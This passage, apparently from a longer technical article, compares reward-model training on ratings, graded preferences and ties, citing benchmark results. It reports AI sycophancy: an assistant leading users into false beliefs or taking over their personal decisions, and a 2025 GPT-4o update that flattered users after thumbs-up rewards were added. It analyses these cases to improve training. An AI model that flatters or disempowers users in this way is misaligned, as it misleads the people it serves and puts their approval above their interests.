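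Let d be the reward for the preferred answer minus the reward for the other, and m the strength of the preference, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a gap in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

| Training method | Loss | Overall score | Chat-Hard category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | (r − s)² | 93.0 | 84.2 |
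| Plain Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d − m) | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | −m log σ(d) | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | −m log σ(d) | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The three Bradley-Terry losses all widen the gap between the two answers, but they push with different strengths, measured by the steepness of the loss. At a gap of 1, the plain loss has a steepness of 0.27, whether annotators called the winner slightly or much better. For a "much better" pair, the steepness is 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. At a gap of 3, the scaled loss's steepness falls to 0.14, but the margin loss's is still 0.50 because it is designed to push the gap beyond m. The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair as three "slightly better" pairs and does not set how wide the gap should be.

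Training on plain comparisons worked less well than training on individual ratings, even in the Chat-Hard category, which Wang and colleagues describe as comparing good answers with great ones. Using the strength of each preference in the loss nearly closed the gap. Training on the ratings first and the preferences afterwards gave the best result, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But this only helped with the scaled loss. Starting from the same regression model, the plain loss scored 92.7 and the margin loss 93.0, no better than the ratings alone. Wang and colleagues reached 94.1 by extrapolation, moving the model's parameters about 50% further in the direction that preference training had moved them.

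These differences are small. If every prompt counted equally, 0.7 points would be about 21 of the 2,985 prompts. Each method has only one published score, and some of the Chat-Hard labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

More importantly, the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 were well spread out, so regression had plenty to learn from. The experiment shows that ratings are useful when they vary, but not how much they add when nearly all of them are at the maximum. A closer test would train one model on the coherence ratings, about 70% of which were at the maximum, and another on comparisons of coherence.

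The regression model's predictions usually lie between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, while the extrapolated Bradley-Terry model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the RewardBench answers. Bradley-Terry rewards have no built-in ceiling, but developers can use them only to choose the best of several answers to a prompt, not to remove every answer below a certain standard.

The scores date from October 2024, and RewardBench has since reached a ceiling too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say it is no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because some score above 95%. Their new dataset has 40,476 pairs, over four times as many as its predecessor. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests. Both scores were about 10 points above the previous best. Annotators still had no tie option, and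 the team still excluded pairs with an average preference of zero from reward-model training.

The new dataset also suggests a weakness in using preference strength. One contractor's annotators mostly chose "better", while another's, who handled the non-English languages, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the annotators' training was the cause, a scaled loss would weight the first contractor's pairs about twice as heavily for the same difference in quality.

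### Learning from ties

Developers often throw away ties before training, but a tie contains information. If two answers really are equally good, a reward model should give them similar scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tried to use this information. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

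reward = β × log(new probability / old probability)

DPO applies the plain Bradley-Terry loss to the difference d between the two answers' rewards. If the answers are really tied but one is labeled the winner, the loss still pushes their rewards apart, and its gradient with respect to d has magnitude 0.50 when d is 0.

Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models from the previous section. In the Rao-Kupper version, with α as the margin, the losses are, apart from a constant:

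loss for a win = −log σ(d − α)

loss for a tie = −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α)

The loss for a tie is lowest when d, the difference between the two rewards, is 0, so training on ties pulls the rewards together. With the margin set so that two equal answers tie half the time, the gradient of this loss with respect to d is 0 when d is 0 and 0.37 when d is 1. The Davidson version has a weaker pull, with a gradient of 0.12 when d is 1.

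They tested both new losses on translation and on summaries of online posts. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse at nearly every setting, but the new losses could use the same pairs without making the results worse. The ties mainly kept the trained model closer to the original one.

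An equation in their paper explains why. If raters prefer one answer with probability p, ideal DPO training multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by:

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

For a true tie, p is 50% and the multiplier is 1, so training should not change the balance between the two answers. Training on ties can be useful because it discourages the model from developing preferences that raters don't have, but this is a smaller benefit than better translations.

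When annotators have no tie option and guess at random, the effect on average is the same as counting each tie as half a win for each answer. The previous section showed that this shrinks the gap between models. Liu and colleagues proved that such guessing also shrinks the gaps in a reward model. With the tie margin that Chen and colleagues chose, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.77 and a gap of 3 as 2.54. Small gaps shrink by the largest proportion, about a quarter.

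They corrected for this by solving for the true gap during training. On a set of human preferences without ties, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decisive comparisons when one language model judged and in 53.7% when another did.

Liu and colleagues also trained on ties directly. They couldn't afford to collect ties from people, so they asked two language models which pairs in the dataset were equally good. One found 847 ties and the other 3,553, out of more than 160,000 pairs. Training that accounted for ties improved relative to ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the data grew, and it was clearly ahead when the data contained only ties. That last comparison was easy to win, because ordinary DPO had to learn from winners in pairs that a language model considered equal.

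In both studies, the ties came from automatic measures or other models, so neither shows what would happen with ties from human raters near a ceiling. A loss for ties could do harm in that case. The imaginary rater in the first section gave five stars to both ways of working out a tip, although one was plainly better. If a developer recorded those two fives as a tie, the loss would pull the two answers' rewards together and teach the model that the difference doesn't matter. Discarding the pair would be better, and asking the rater to compare the answers would be better still. Developers should apply these losses only to ties from direct comparisons whose instructions define a tie as equal quality.

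### A test for equally good answers

Reward models can also invent differences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test for this with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two checks:

1. Does every correct answer score higher than every incorrect one?
2. Is the gap between correct and incorrect answers wider than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers?

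Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers, red, green and violet, at 5.0, 4.2 and 4.0, and a wrong answer, pink, at 3.8. It passes the first check but fails the second, because the correct answers differ by up to 1.0 while violet scores only 0.2 above pink. A language model trained on these scores would gain five times as much from switching from violet to red as from switching from pink to violet, so it would learn to say "red" every time before it reliably learned to avoid "pink".

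The leading reward models in 2025 scored between 67% and 91% on these prompts. Malik and colleagues found that the scores were only weakly related to success on other tasks, perhaps because those tasks don't require the same skill. Researchers still use RewardBench 2 as a whole, for instance in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), but *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties because they don't fit its method of evaluation.

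A saturated reward model that gave every acceptable answer the same top score and every wrong answer a lower one would pass both checks on every prompt in this test. The other five categories wouldn't expose the saturation either, because each of their prompts has one suitable answer and three that fail in some definite way, such as a factual error, a broken instruction or a wrong result in mathematics. RewardBench 2 therefore tests whether a reward model can recognize faults and avoid arbitrary preferences among acceptable answers, but not whether it can separate a good answer from an excellent one. Testing this requires pairs in which both answers are sound and experts agree that one is better.

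A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. When the reward model came from the same family as the language model and had seen similar prompts, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good results. When the families differed, even high-scoring reward models often failed to help. Accuracy mattered more when the reward model only chose the best of 16 finished answers, and benchmark scores correlated with the results of that selection at 0.87. The loss at a ceiling may therefore matter most when developers use the scores to select answers, as in the example with length.

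### When raters approve of the wrong thing

Unsaturated ratings can also mislead training. Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude's thumbs data came up earlier, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", where the assistant might lead someone to believe something false, make a moral judgement for them, or take over a personal decision, such as what to write to a partner. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

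Users gave these conversations, which could harm them, a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds of risk. This is not a ceiling effect, because no group could have stood out if nearly every conversation had received a thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users may have liked other things about these conversations.

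They then tested whether a preference model (a reward model trained on preferences) also favoured disempowering answers, as the users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best one from increasingly large sets of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among its picks should have risen as the sets grew if the model favoured them, and fallen if it penalised them. The share changed little.

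This is partly reassuring, because the preference model did not fully reproduce the bias in the thumbs ratings. But it did not reliably protect against that bias either, and a model completely insensitive to the issue would have produced the same flat result. The prompts were artificial and the language model that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

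### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when training uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

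The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and these changes may also have contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published the weights of the different rewards or separate tests of each change. Its account therefore supports the claim that thumbs data contributed, but doesn't establish how much.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product. The overall results were positive. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it. OpenAI doesn't report the comparison results separately, but they evidently didn't raise enough concern to stop the release.

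### Two problems with different remedies

Planted pairs can also show whether the problem is the scale or the raters' preference. For example, one answer to someone with a bad business plan could be frank, and the other could flatter them and leave out the main risk. If both get five stars but raters choose the frank answer when they compare the two directly, the scale can't register the improvement. If they choose the flattering answer, the problem is their preference.

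Having raters compare answers fixes the compressed scale but not any bias in their preferences. If raters like flattery, comparisons give training a clearer signal in the wrong direction. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer to the frank one and β is 0.1, the equation from Chen and colleagues implies that ideal training would multiply the odds of the flattering answer relative to the frank one by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58.

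A ceiling in one reward can also increase the influence of a bad preference in another. Suppose a developer adds a thumbs score to a main reward, and a frank answer beats a flattering one by 0.20 on the main reward but loses by 0.05 on thumbs. The flattering answer gets the higher total only if thumbs have more than four times the weight of the main reward. If a ceiling on the main reward shrinks the frank answer's lead to 0.02, thumbs need only more than 0.4 times the weight. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anything like this happened with GPT-4o, but a team that adds a new reward should check how much the existing one still varies among its model's best answers.

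Developers can correct the preference itself only with judgements from other people or judgements made later. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns from expert testers block a launch. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction.

Their data indicate when asking for ratings later would help. Conversations in which users sent a message Claude had written for them and then said they regretted it got far fewer thumbs up than average, so people mark an answer down once they see the harm. But when users had come to believe something false, the share of thumbs up stayed above average, and most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. Asking them again a month later might produce the same thumbs up, and only someone who checked the facts would notice the problem.
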